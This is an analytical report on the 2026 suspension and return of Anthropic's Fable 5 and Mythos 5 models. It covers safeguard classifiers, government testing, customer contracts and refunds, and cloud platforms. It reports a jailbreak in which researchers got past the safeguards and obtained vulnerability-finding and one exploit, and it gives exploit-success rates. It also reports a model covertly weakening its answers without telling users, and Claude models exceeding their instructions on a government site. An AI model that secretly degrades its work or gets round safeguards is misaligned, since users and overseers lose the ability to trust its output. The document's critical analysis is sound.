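Repeated alarms from one account are more informative than a single alarm, but only to a degree, because false alarms cluster among certain users. Someone who maintains security software will trigger the classifier all day, and looks much like an attacker who does the same. The chance that an innocent user sets off three alarms in a row is therefore higher than 1 in 125,000, which is what it would be if false alarms occurred at random.

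### What CAISI is supposed to have found

According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That verdict doesn't show that the repair made much difference, because it also applies to the old safeguards, which Amazon's researchers had already bypassed.

CAISI doesn't appear to have published its own account. NIST, the standards agency to which CAISI belongs, lists its assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but none of Fable 5, though the list may be incomplete. CAISI can publish quickly. It and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was released on 16 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) apparently came out before the planned release of the model's weights on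 27 July.

A full report on how testers attacked Fable 5 would help the next attacker and could reveal confidential details of the safeguards that Anthropic had presumably shared. But CAISI could safely have published how long its researchers worked, how much access they had, whether they could adapt their attacks, and how often they succeeded. Those facts would let outsiders judge what "extraordinarily strong" means.

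Lutnick came closest to an official statement when he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but he gave no results. Later accounts sometimes make the evidence look firmer than it is. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes CAISI's test as independent but quotes the same two words from Anthropic's announcement, so it isn't a second source.

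Still, the CAISI researchers' praise deserves some weight, even at second hand, because they have found flaws in Anthropic's safeguards before. Anthropic gave them and their British counterparts early versions of its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the government testers found a range of vulnerabilities, some before release and some after. FAR.AI's public leaderboard, on which Fable 5 held up while two rival models did not, also supports their assessment.

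According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company commissioned two outside organisations to test the cyber safeguards of its next model, Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, and ran automated tests with a third, Gray Swan. But Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that the institute can still find problems later, but can no longer get the safeguards changed before launch.

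### The order in which access came back

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and he listed them in an annex. Axios noted that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that the model would reach the wrong people. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

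Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. This makes sense if the main question was who would use each model. The government could check a list of about a hundred American institutions that would use Mythos 5, but anyone with an account could use Fable 5, and only its safeguards could keep a malicious user from using Mythos 5's abilities.

It also means that the first stage, which came only five days before the second, produced almost no evidence for it. Staged releases are useful because a developer can watch a small group, fix what goes wrong and then admit more people. OpenAI did roughly this in the summer, when it restarted its internal research one workload at a time. But vetted partners using Mythos 5 for cyber defence couldn't show whether Fable 5's new classifier would hold up under public use, or how often it would interrupt an ordinary programmer.

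Fable 5 returned without a trial stage. For the first week, subscribers on most plans could use up to half of their weekly usage allowance on it, and after that they needed usage credits. This limit seems meant to manage price or capacity rather than risk. Anthropic could have reopened the model to a few thousand established business accounts first, measured the false positives, and invited outside testers to attack the classifier for a week. Everyone else would have waited longer, which is a significant drawback given that the reported jailbreak was minor.

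Mythos 5's return had a different weakness: nobody published the condition for moving to the next stage. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, reported that about 200 firms had access to a Mythos model in early June, well above the roughly 100 institutions on Lutnick's list. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still working with the government to readmit the rest. Two months later it used nearly the same words about Mythos 5.1, which only a set of US organisations could use. The export controls had ended by then, so it isn't clear why the foreign partners still lacked access.

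### What Anthropic promised

When Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, he based the decision partly on three commitments from Anthropic. Sobhan, citing a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, lists them:

- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Only the commitment on protocols had appeared in the letter of 26 June. The other two may have been conditions for Fable 5's return, or Anthropic may have agreed to them earlier without Lutnick mentioning it. The published descriptions of the three commitments give no numbers or deadlines, and Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms remain undisclosed. It isn't clear whose malicious activity Anthropic has to report. A Russian hacker using Fable 5 would surely count, but a Claude model that went beyond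 its instructions on a government website, as some did that year, might not.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own on the same day. They are more detailed than Lutnick's three, though Anthropic said some of the work was already under way.

| Undertaking | What outsiders could measure | What stays vague |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help | Whether testing began before release, and how many days before | It covers only models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security |
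| Tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, share the new safeguards, send threat reports before publication, and join the federal clearinghouse for software flaws | Whether Anthropic joined; the time from each discovery to each notice, if someone published it | "Quickly" and "significant" |
| Set up teams for joint research and provide computing power | Number of staff and amount of computing, if published | "Significant" computing power |
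| Work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry | Whether a standard exists and who has adopted it | How hard Anthropic has to try |

Early access is the easiest to measure, because measuring it takes only two dates. The undertaking on jailbreaks matters more for a model that is already public, but as written, it would let Anthropic take a week over a serious jailbreak and still argue that it had been quick. Anthropic could make this undertaking measurable by promising, for example, to notify CAISI within 24 hours of confirming any jailbreak above a certain level on its new severity scale.

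Anthropic also promised to watch Fable 5 more closely. It was creating a team to monitor, around the clock, the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers report flaws to companies. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that criminals were using to cripple power grids or banks, it would start putting temporary defences in place as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It already searched past use for patterns of abuse, which can catch attackers the classifier missed.

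### When could the government suspend the models again?

In the 30 June letter, Lutnick reserved Commerce's right to reconsider and to reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

Anthropic can try to keep its commitments, but it has no control over whether "circumstances change", which could mean a new jailbreak, a stronger Chinese model, a war or a new Commerce Secretary. A government needs some room to respond to dangers it hasn't foreseen. But a company that can't tell which findings would lead to another shutdown has less reason to report them, and the government had just asked Anthropic to report its findings.

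Anthropic hasn't said what would justify a suspension either. Its plan for the worst jailbreaks is to deploy temporary defences, but the plan doesn't specify what happens if they fail. A usable rule might be that Anthropic will suspend Fable 5 if outside testers confirm that a jailbreak lets attackers build exploits that no other available tool can build, and no temporary defence stops it within a day. Every part of that rule is debatable, but users, officials and the company would know roughly what to expect.

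The government may have intended to fill the gap with general rules. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* says the Financial Times reported, around the time of Fable 5's return, that the White House was speeding up work on a more systematic way to approve models, with CAISI and the National Security Agency in leading roles. The voluntary framework that followed in August concerns tests of hacking ability and doesn't appear to define when the government would suspend a model already in use.

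### The record since July

Anthropic's first large reduction in false positives was in biology and was unrelated to Amazon's report. The company had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, describes how the company narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests.

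In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology conversations sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain a lab result or help a student with biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic defends starting with a broad block, arguing that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

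Programmers waited until 1 September for a reduction in false positives, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and told users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the stricter classifier of 1 July, some of the improvement only reversed the extra interruptions that classifier had caused. The System Card also reports fewer false positives for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at its launch, so programmers do seem to have ended up better off than in June. Fable 5.1's safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

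In the invented example above, a 60% cut would lower the share of harmless requests that get flagged from 2% to 0.8%, but more than 98% of alarms would still be false.

Part of that 60% came from Anthropic's decision to let any user search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1. Amazon's researchers had alarmed the government in June by getting Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities, and less than three months later Anthropic was offering that ability to the public in a stronger model. Anthropic still blocked the model from writing exploits, which Amazon's researchers had also gotten Fable 5 to do in one case, and from searching compiled programs for flaws, which attackers do more often than defenders.

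Anthropic's test results support drawing the line between finding flaws and building exploits. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials on a set of open-source programs. Opus 5, which already allowed such searches, did so in 79.4%, so blocking them on Fable 5.1 would have done little to hinder an attacker. Mythos 5.1 was much better than Opus 5 at building exploits. Given known crashes in an old version of Firefox, with some of the browser's usual defences left out, it built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. A jailbreak that unlocked this ability would be far more serious than the one in Amazon's report.

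Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reported an unconfirmed claim of a new jailbreak that circulated within days of Fable 5's return. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. "Critical" is the top level of its severity scale, so Anthropic may still have found jailbreaks at any of the lower levels. It could clarify this by publishing how many reports it received through HackerOne and how it graded them.

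Anthropic's monitoring found no cyberattack that used Fable or Mythos. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include a Russian espionage group that used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever security software detected it, and criminals who stole data from companies for ransom. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model concerned distillation.

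This evidence is encouraging but limited. The public had Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices. Attackers may also have seen no need for Fable 5 because older models were already so useful to them. Their use of older models matters for the repair too, because requests that Fable 5 blocks go to an Opus model. That model has its own safeguards, but it belongs to a family that attackers were using.

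A company's own monitoring can also fail for months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported on an eleven-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in August. The lapse affected conversations with contractors, not Fable 5's public service, but it is a good reason for someone outside the company to check that the safeguards are on.

There is little public evidence that Anthropic kept its commitments to the government, and none that it broke them. It shared intelligence about the attacks with authorities "where appropriate", and it developed an access programme for biologists in partnership with the government. The industry has a draft severity scale and a later proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, but no standard that every developer has adopted. The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have reimposed its controls. Officials may be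 satisfied, or they may not want to repeat the events of June.

### Was the repair beside the point?

A sceptic could argue that politics decided when the models came back, and that the classifier merely gave both sides something to announce. A fair amount of evidence supports this. Anthropic's tests suggested that far weaker models could produce what Amazon's researchers had obtained. CAISI reportedly thought the safeguards were extraordinarily strong even before the repair. Mythos 5 returned without needing the new classifier, and the three commitments in the final letter are about cooperation and don't mention the classifier.

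Personal relations also seem to have mattered in the talks, which suggests that the issue was not only whether a classifier worked. Wingrove and Metz reported that Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped to reduce friction. Lutnick addressed the letters of 26 and 30 June to Tom Brown, not to Amodei.

The government says it was dealing with a security risk throughout. According to Wingrove and Metz, officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once their security concerns had been addressed. S&P Global reported Kessler's later testimony that the June order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". The order of events gives him some support. On 26 June, officials released Mythos 5 to institutions they trusted but kept Fable 5 offline until it had stronger safeguards. They could have released both models that day if they had wanted only a political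 settlement.

The two explanations also overlap. Lutnick said in June that he feared foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. A classifier that blocks one technique does little to prevent that, while an approved list of users and a duty to report malicious activity do more. On that view, the promises to cooperate were the main remedy, and the classifier dealt with the incident that had prompted action.

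The repair was probably necessary for Fable 5's return, because it would have been awkward for Lutnick to release the model with the reported bypass still open. It was probably not sufficient, since he also asked for the commitments. It hardly mattered for Mythos 5. A published CAISI assessment comparing the old and new safeguards would show whether the classifier played a larger role than this.

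Nobody could have offered the government a complete fix for jailbreaks, and Reddie warns that insisting on one might rule out useful frontier models. By letting Fable 5 return, officials accepted that some jailbreaks would remain. They haven't disclosed how much risk they would accept, so another developer would have to find out by negotiating.

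## What are users and paying customers owed?

Users and paying customers are owed very little under their contracts. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a model without notice when the law requires it, and its business and US consumer terms deny liability for what customers lose as a result. Consumers in the European Union and the UK have somewhat stronger rights, mainly to cancel and recover part of their fee. Fair treatment requires more, including prompt information and some credit for the lost access. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, it told customers the same evening and reportedly offered refunds to some new subscribers, but it doesn't appear to have compensated customers in general.

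### What the contracts allow

Companies and programmers who pay for Claude through the API agree to Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. Under these terms, Anthropic may suspend any part of the service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits serving the customer, that something threatens the service, or that serving the customer would become materially more expensive. Anthropic promises "reasonable efforts" to give written notice and to resume service once the cause is gone. It accepts no liability for the customer's losses during the suspension.

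Individual subscribers agree to separate consumer terms. The version that covers the United States, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), lets the company suspend any part of the service without notice and doesn't guarantee that a particular feature will always be available. Anthropic offers better terms to consumers in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), and British consumers get much the same terms as Europeans.

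| Customer | Notice of a suspension | Refund | Limit on damages | Where to bring a dispute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US consumer | None required | The unused part of the fee, if Anthropic ends the subscription and the user hasn't broken the terms | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is more | Courts in San Francisco |
| EEA consumer | 30 days where feasible, none in urgent or legal cases | As in the US, and also if the user cancels after a material change | Six months' fees or €100, unless the law requires more | Irish or local courts |
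| UK consumer | As in the EEA | As in the EEA | Six months' fees or £100, unless the law requires more | UK courts |
| Business | "Reasonable efforts" | None promised for a suspension | Nothing for a permitted suspension, otherwise 12 months' fees | Arbitration in San Francisco or Dublin |

The refund rules apply only to subscriptions bought on Anthropic's website. Anyone who subscribed through an app store has to follow the store's refund policy.

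Some large customers negotiate a service-level agreement, in which the provider promises a minimum uptime and gives credits if it falls short. Anthropic makes no such promise in its standard business terms and warns that service may be interrupted. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Models News* (2026) told enterprise customers that standard service-level agreements almost never cover a suspension ordered by a government.

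Customers get far more warning when Anthropic retires a model on schedule. The company has promised API customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, which gives them time to test a replacement.

Companies' terms matter even where consumer law is strong, because the law relies on them to establish what quality and suitability customers can expect (Blankvoort, Shaaban and colleagues, 2026). A company that has never promised any particular model can more easily argue that it broke no promise when one becomes unavailable.

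### What could customers have claimed?

An American company with only American employees that had built a product on Fable 5 could argue that the suspension clause didn't apply, because the June order covered only foreign nationals and so didn't prohibit Anthropic from serving the company. The argument is decent, but Anthropic has good answers. The clause requires only a reasonable belief that service is prohibited. Anthropic had no quick way to check who worked for each customer, and building one would have raised its costs, which is a separate ground for suspension. The terms also excuse failures caused by events beyond a party's reasonable control.

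Even if the company won, it would gain little. Anthropic's general limits on liability exclude lost profits, lost contracts and the cost of buying a substitute. If the company had paid Anthropic $50,000 over the previous year and lost a $500,000 contract because its product stopped working, it could recover at most $50,000, and probably nothing, because the lost contract is excluded. API customers also pay for what they use, so they weren't charged for Fable 5 while it was unavailable. This may be partly why Legion LegalTech, the customer that went to court in June, sued the government and not Anthropic.

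Subscribers pay in advance, so they have more reason to ask for a refund. American subscribers had no contractual right to one, because they kept their subscriptions and could still use the older Claude models. European and British subscribers could cancel and recover the unused part of their fee if losing Fable 5 counted as a material change to the service. The terms excuse Anthropic from giving 30 days' notice in urgent legal cases, but that exception doesn't remove the right to this refund. Someone who subscribed on 10 June to get Fable 5 would have a strong case, but the case would be weak for someone who had happily used an older model for a year.

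An earlier European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* also describes a legal right to cancel within 14 days of subscribing, for any reason, with a deduction from the refund for use so far. A person who subscribed on 9 June, when Fable 5 launched, could therefore cancel until 23 June. The US version gives residents of Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Taiwan a similar right for seven days, which would have ended on 16 June for someone who subscribed at launch.

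British consumers have an express right to sue if Anthropic suspends their access in breach of its terms. That right doesn't help much in a case like Fable 5's, because the same terms let the company suspend access to comply with the law.

Irish law governs Anthropic's EEA terms, and Anthropic accepts that these terms don't affect consumers' statutory rights. Claude seems to fit the definition of a digital service in Legal Guide's *Consumer Digital Contracts*, which includes services that let a consumer create, process or store data. Under the Irish rules reproduced in Legal Guide's *Digital Consumer Remedies*, if a digital service doesn't match the contract, the provider must correct it in the shortest possible time, given the complexity of the service, the seriousness of the fault and the effort involved. If it doesn't, the consumer may be entitled to a proportionate price reduction or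 to end the contract.

Anthropic would probably reply that it sold a subscription to Claude, not to Fable 5, and restored the model as soon as the government allowed. No court appears to have decided such a case.

A successful claim would also be small. Fable 5 was offline for about 18 days, or 60% of a 30-day billing month. If a $20 subscription was worthless without Fable 5, the refund would be $12. If the model made up a quarter of the plan's value, the refund would be $3, or $30 on a $200 plan. Few people will spend months arguing with a company over $3, so subscribers' compensation depends mostly on what the company volunteers.

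### What Fable 5's users received

On 12 June, Anthropic's developer account told customers that open sessions would end with an error, new ones would run on another model, and API requests for Fable 5 would fail. Programmers needed that information more than an apology, though Anthropic also apologised on its website and, as Fortune (2026) reported, on X. It said its other models were unaffected and promised more details within 24 hours, but did not publish its fullest account of the jailbreak until 30 June.

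Tech Jack Solutions, citing Forbes, reported that people who had upgraded to a Pro, Max or Team plan between 9 and 14 June could get a pro rata refund from Anthropic if they cancelled by 20 June. The site had found no Anthropic page confirming those dates. If the report is right, Anthropic was more generous than its US terms, which make most payments non-refundable. Choosing these customers was sensible because they were the most likely to have paid for Fable 5 in particular. But they had to decide by the deadline whether to take a refund or wait for a model that had no return date.

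When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July. After that, they needed usage credits. Anthropic thanked users for "bearing with us through this disruption", but its announcement didn't mention refunds or credits for the lost time. TweakTown's *Anthropic brings Fable 5 back, but customers get fewer free days* pointed out that subscribers would get less included time than Anthropic had originally offered.

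Anthropic then extended the included access twice. Android Authority reported the first extension, to 12 July. The Free Press Journal added that Anthropic announced this extension only hours before the 7 July deadline, and the second, to 19 July, early on 13 July, after the included access had expired. Subscribers benefited from both extensions but couldn't plan around them. For example, a small firm that bought credits on 12 July to finish a project would have learned the next morning that it hadn't needed them.

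The extensions gave subscribers 19 days of included access after the return, about as long as the suspension had lasted. Anthropic didn't describe this as compensation, and the weekly limit made those days worth less than the ones in June. Still, a developer could deliberately compensate subscribers this way by adding the lost days to every affected subscription. Subscribers wouldn't have to apply, and the developer would provide computing power instead of cash.

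From 20 July, Fable 5 was included as standard in Max plans and premium Team seats, still capped at half of the weekly allowance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that people on Pro plans and standard Team seats have to pay for usage credits to use it. A temporary 50% bonus ended the same day, which cut regular limits by 33%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. The amount available for Fable 5 therefore also fell by a third.

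Pro and standard Team subscribers could claim a one-time $100 credit, but it wasn't compensation for June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) links the credit to the end of included access and limits it to people who had a qualifying plan on 19 July. Someone who had paid for Fable 5 in June but cancelled before that date was therefore ineligible, even though someone who first subscribed on 15 July qualified. Subscribers had to claim the credit by 2 August and spend it by 17 September.

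Capacity and competition explain these changes better than the suspension does. Two days after the return, Mangalam (2026) reported in *Claude Fable 5 is leaving subscriptions, but maybe not for good* that Anthropic planned to put Fable 5 back into subscriptions when it had the capacity. Willison (2026) thought, in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, that competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had forced the company to act. He asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model.

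### An error or a silent substitute?

A developer that suspends a model can reject requests for it or send them to a fallback model. Rejecting requests breaks the customer's product, but the customer knows at once. If the developer sends requests to a weaker model without telling anyone, the product keeps running but its results change.

An invented example shows why the silent change can be worse. A law firm uses Fable 5 to check 1,000 contracts a day. Fable 5 misses a problem in 3% of them, and the fallback model misses one in 5%. If the API returns an error, the firm's checks stop and someone looks into it, probably within the hour. If the developer silently uses the fallback for 18 days, the firm overlooks problems in 360 more contracts than it would have with Fable 5, and has no reason to check them again.

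For someone drafting an email, on the other hand, a slightly weaker answer is much better than none. Anthropic's approach on 12 June suited both kinds of customer fairly well. API requests, which often come from unattended programs, failed, while new sessions ran on another model. Open sessions ended with an error, which was inconvenient but kept a different model from taking over mid-task. A developer could improve on this by letting API customers choose a fallback in advance, naming the model that produced each answer, and charging that model's price.

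Anthropic had just learned how strongly users object to hidden changes. At launch, Fable 5 openly passed certain cybersecurity and biology requests to a weaker model. But when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the systems used to train large models, it gave deliberately weakened answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document.

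Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic argued that it kept Fable 5 from speeding up the work of the people most willing to break the company's terms. Secrecy has some security value, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording. But users couldn't tell whether a poor answer came from the restriction or was an ordinary mistake, so many people whose requests were unaffected also had reason to doubt their results.

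Critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage", and Goldman quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert calling it "appalling" to lose access for his work in such an underhand way. A day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible, which it warned might produce more false positives for users. It also stressed that its restrictions didn't affect most coding and machine-learning work, according to Fortune (2026).

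The apology was right, because customers can work around a restriction they know about. A researcher who sees a refusal can use another model, but might build a month of work on a weakened answer. Developers shouldn't secretly weaken a product for everyone who asks about a certain subject, though in rare cases, such as an attack in progress, they may have good reason to mislead one suspicious account for a short time.

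### Thirty days of stored data

Anthropic also required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. It introduced this rule to investigate and stop jailbreaks, and admitted that the rule had "real costs for us with customers". Staff who learn of a new jailbreak can search the stored conversations for earlier uses of it and find out who was responsible.

Storing customers' data also has drawbacks for them. A law firm or hospital may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their information. Stored data can also leak, and a court can order a company to hand it over. Security specialists, whose work most resembles an attacker's, may have the most sensitive conversations.

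A company can store conversations without training on them. Anthropic's business terms forbid it from training models on customers' content. Its US consumer terms let individuals opt out of training, but Anthropic may still train on conversations it has flagged for safety review. If the same kinds of classifiers flag conversations for review, false positives could affect a user's privacy as well as their work.

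The thirty-day retention period was long enough for the June incident. Fable 5 had been public for less than four days when Anthropic suspended it, so the company should still have had nearly every conversation. Even on 1 July, the oldest were only 22 days old. But if someone reports a jailbreak three months after attackers start using it, Anthropic will have deleted the first two months of evidence, unless it kept flagged conversations for longer.

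Customers give up some privacy for this security measure, so they have a fair claim to know what it achieves. Anthropic could publish how often staff search the stored data, how many attacks they find, and whether the company deletes the rest of the data on time. It could also keep data for less time if customers agree to monitor their own use and report suspicious activity, though it would then have to trust their monitoring.

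### The return that didn't happen

In June, some customers read incorrectly that Fable 5 was available again. Tech Jack Solutions, which advises businesses on AI, reported that Anthropic had restored the model around 18 June, and some versions of the report added that users now faced nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions corrected the report on 22 June in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), having found no support for either claim. Anthropic's status page still listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as suspended.

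The report was easy to believe because an Anthropic executive had said on 18 June that the models would return within days, and Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the suspension so that it could collect users' nationality. Nobody seems to have established where the report came from, but a reader who knew those two facts could easily have guessed the same outcome.

The error could have cost subscribers money. If the reported refund deadline of 20 June was correct, a subscriber who believed on 18 June that Fable 5 was back could have missed the deadline and learned of the error two days later. A false report of identity checks also helps criminals, who can send customers a fake "verify your nationality" page to collect their passport details.

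Even the corrected article still contained errors. It gave the length of the shutdown as six days, a figure apparently left over from the false version, and it wrongly included green-card holders among the foreign nationals covered by the order. An employer who relied on it might have planned to exclude staff who were allowed to use the model.

Anthropic's status page was accurate, but it listed the model only as "suspended", which told customers little about when it would return. Prediction markets were also uncertain in mid-June, putting the chance of a US return by 1 July at roughly 58% to 67%. A developer in this position could publish a dated update every two or three days, even when nothing has changed, and say when the next one will come. It could also name and correct false reports. It might not be able to discuss talks with the government, but it could still tell customers that the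 model is offline and that it isn't asking anyone for identity documents.

### What GPT-4o's users asked for

Removing a model can upset users who are attached to it as well as disrupt their work. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built routines around the older model, while others missed its warmer manner and said they had lost a companion. The next day, Sam Altman promised to let paying subscribers use GPT-4o again, and it was back in their menu within a week. He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

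These users already had a newer model that OpenAI considered better, but they wanted to keep the old one or at least have time to prepare for losing it. A refund wouldn't have given them either. A developer that suspends a model for security reasons can't offer those things, but it can preserve users' conversations, tell them plainly that a different model is answering, and say whether it expects the old one to return.

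Users' attachment to a model is a reason to handle a suspension carefully, but it isn't evidence that the model is safe or good for them. OpenAI had reversed an update to this same model a few months earlier because the update made it flatter people, and flattery can win people's affection. Few people could have grown attached to Fable 5 in three days. A developer that has to switch off a model people have confided in for a year should expect much more distress and have support staff ready.

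### What customers can do themselves

Because contracts offer so little protection, customers have to guard against a sudden loss of access themselves. Tech Jack Solutions advised companies to find out which of their automated processes depended on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Many companies may not know, since some employees use models through their own accounts and others through products bought from a supplier.

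The most useful precaution is a second model that the company has already tested on its own work. The company might keep 200 past tasks with known good answers and run them on both models every month. If the second model does nearly as well, the company can switch within minutes. If not, it knows in advance which tasks a person needs to check. Fable 5's customers also needed a fallback with similar features. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Fable 5 had a context window of a million tokens, so it could read very long documents at once. A fallback with a smaller window might handle short questions well but fail on those documents.

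Another Claude model would have been a sufficient backup in June, because the order didn't cover the older ones. A backup from a different developer also protects customers if the first developer loses its whole service or closes their account. Customers whose work can't stop can keep an open model on their own machines, as Hugging Face did after the July break-in. That model will probably be weaker and someone has to maintain it, so this makes sense mainly for hospitals, security teams and others for whom a day's interruption would be serious.

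Programmers should also request models by their exact names. Some services accept a general name that leads to whichever version the developer currently recommends, so the model can change even if the customer's code doesn't. Requesting an exact name produces an error when that model is no longer available, which is easier to notice. Exact names have to be updated whenever the developer retires a version, so Tech Jack Solutions sensibly advises searching for outdated ones. Customers who record which model produced each answer can find and recheck work after an unexpected switch.

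Customers benefit from having more than one way to reach the same model. *Fable 5 returns* (The News International, 2026) reported that Fable 5 came back first through Anthropic's own apps and API, while customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait. A company that normally uses one of those clouds could keep a small direct account with Anthropic as a backup.

Someone needs the authority to make the switch at night or on a weekend. Fable 5 stopped answering late on a Friday evening in the eastern United States, already Saturday in Europe. A one-page plan could name that person, list the tasks that must continue, and mark the ones staff will do by hand. It could also note which employees are foreign nationals, in case of a similar order. Large customers renewing their contracts can ask for better terms, such as the right to leave a long commitment if a named model is unavailable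 for more than a week. Most individuals can't negotiate, but those who subscribe mainly for one new model can pay monthly instead of yearly.

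## What are cloud platforms, security partners and authorities owed?

Laws and contracts give these groups few rights when a developer suspends a model or finds that one has misbehaved. Cloud platforms need prompt instructions and a clear explanation to give their customers. Security partners need a way to keep working, people who report faults need a timely answer, and victims need an early warning. In June 2026, Amazon's cloud customers learned of the suspension about four hours after Anthropic received the government's order. American security partners waited two weeks to get Mythos 5 back, and foreign partners were given no date. Developers must report certain serious incidents to regulators in California and the European Union, but those rules don't generally cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody.

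### Cloud platforms

The Commerce Department sent its letter only to Anthropic, but Anthropic couldn't switch off every copy of the models itself, because Amazon runs the copies on its Bedrock service. Amazon carried out Anthropic's decision. Its notice to customers, preserved in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), stated that Anthropic "has asked us to revoke access" for all users in all regions.

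Customers who use Claude on Microsoft's cloud pay through Microsoft, but Anthropic runs the models itself. Microsoft (2026) describes Anthropic as the "SLA provider", the company responsible for any promised level of service.

Anthropic posted a status notice at 8:50pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Amazon posted its notice 36 minutes later. Anthropic's heading was premature, because Fable 5 kept responding to Simon Willison's script for another 69 minutes.

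The platform has to tell end customers, since it holds their accounts. Amazon's notice linked to Anthropic's statement and told customers they could keep using the other Claude models. But although the problem affected every region, Amazon listed it under Northern Virginia, as Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) also shows. A customer in Europe who checked only the local status could have missed the notice.

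GitHub (2026), which offers Claude in its Copilot programming assistant, apologised in a note at the top of its three-day-old Fable 5 launch announcement and listed the Claude models that still worked. This was a sensible place for the note because anyone looking up how to use Fable 5 would find it.

Google Cloud kept a poorer record. Its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's launch on 9 June but have no June or July entry for its withdrawal or return. Google may have told customers by email or on a status page. Still, when it retired xAI's Grok 4.1 models that summer, it used the same notes to give customers six weeks' warning, describe the error they would see and list some replacements. Google couldn't have given six weeks' warning for Fable 5, but it could have published the error and replacements on the evening of the withdrawal.

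Anthropic didn't explain why it gave a return date for its own services but not for the cloud platforms. One likely reason is that Amazon had to install and test the new classifier on its own copies of the model.

Amazon's customers hardly waited. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 3:50pm Japanese time on 1 July. That was 2:50am in New York and still 30 June in San Francisco, so some Bedrock customers may have had Fable 5 back before Anthropic's own users did.

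| Service | Suspension | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own apps and API | Notice at 8:50pm Eastern on 12 June, last answer at about 9:59pm | 1 July, hour not announced |
| Amazon Bedrock | Notice at 9:26pm on 12 June | Working by 2:50am Eastern on 1 July |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June | 1 July |
| Vercel AI Gateway | 12 June | 1 July |
| Google Cloud | No entry in its release notes | No entry in its release notes |

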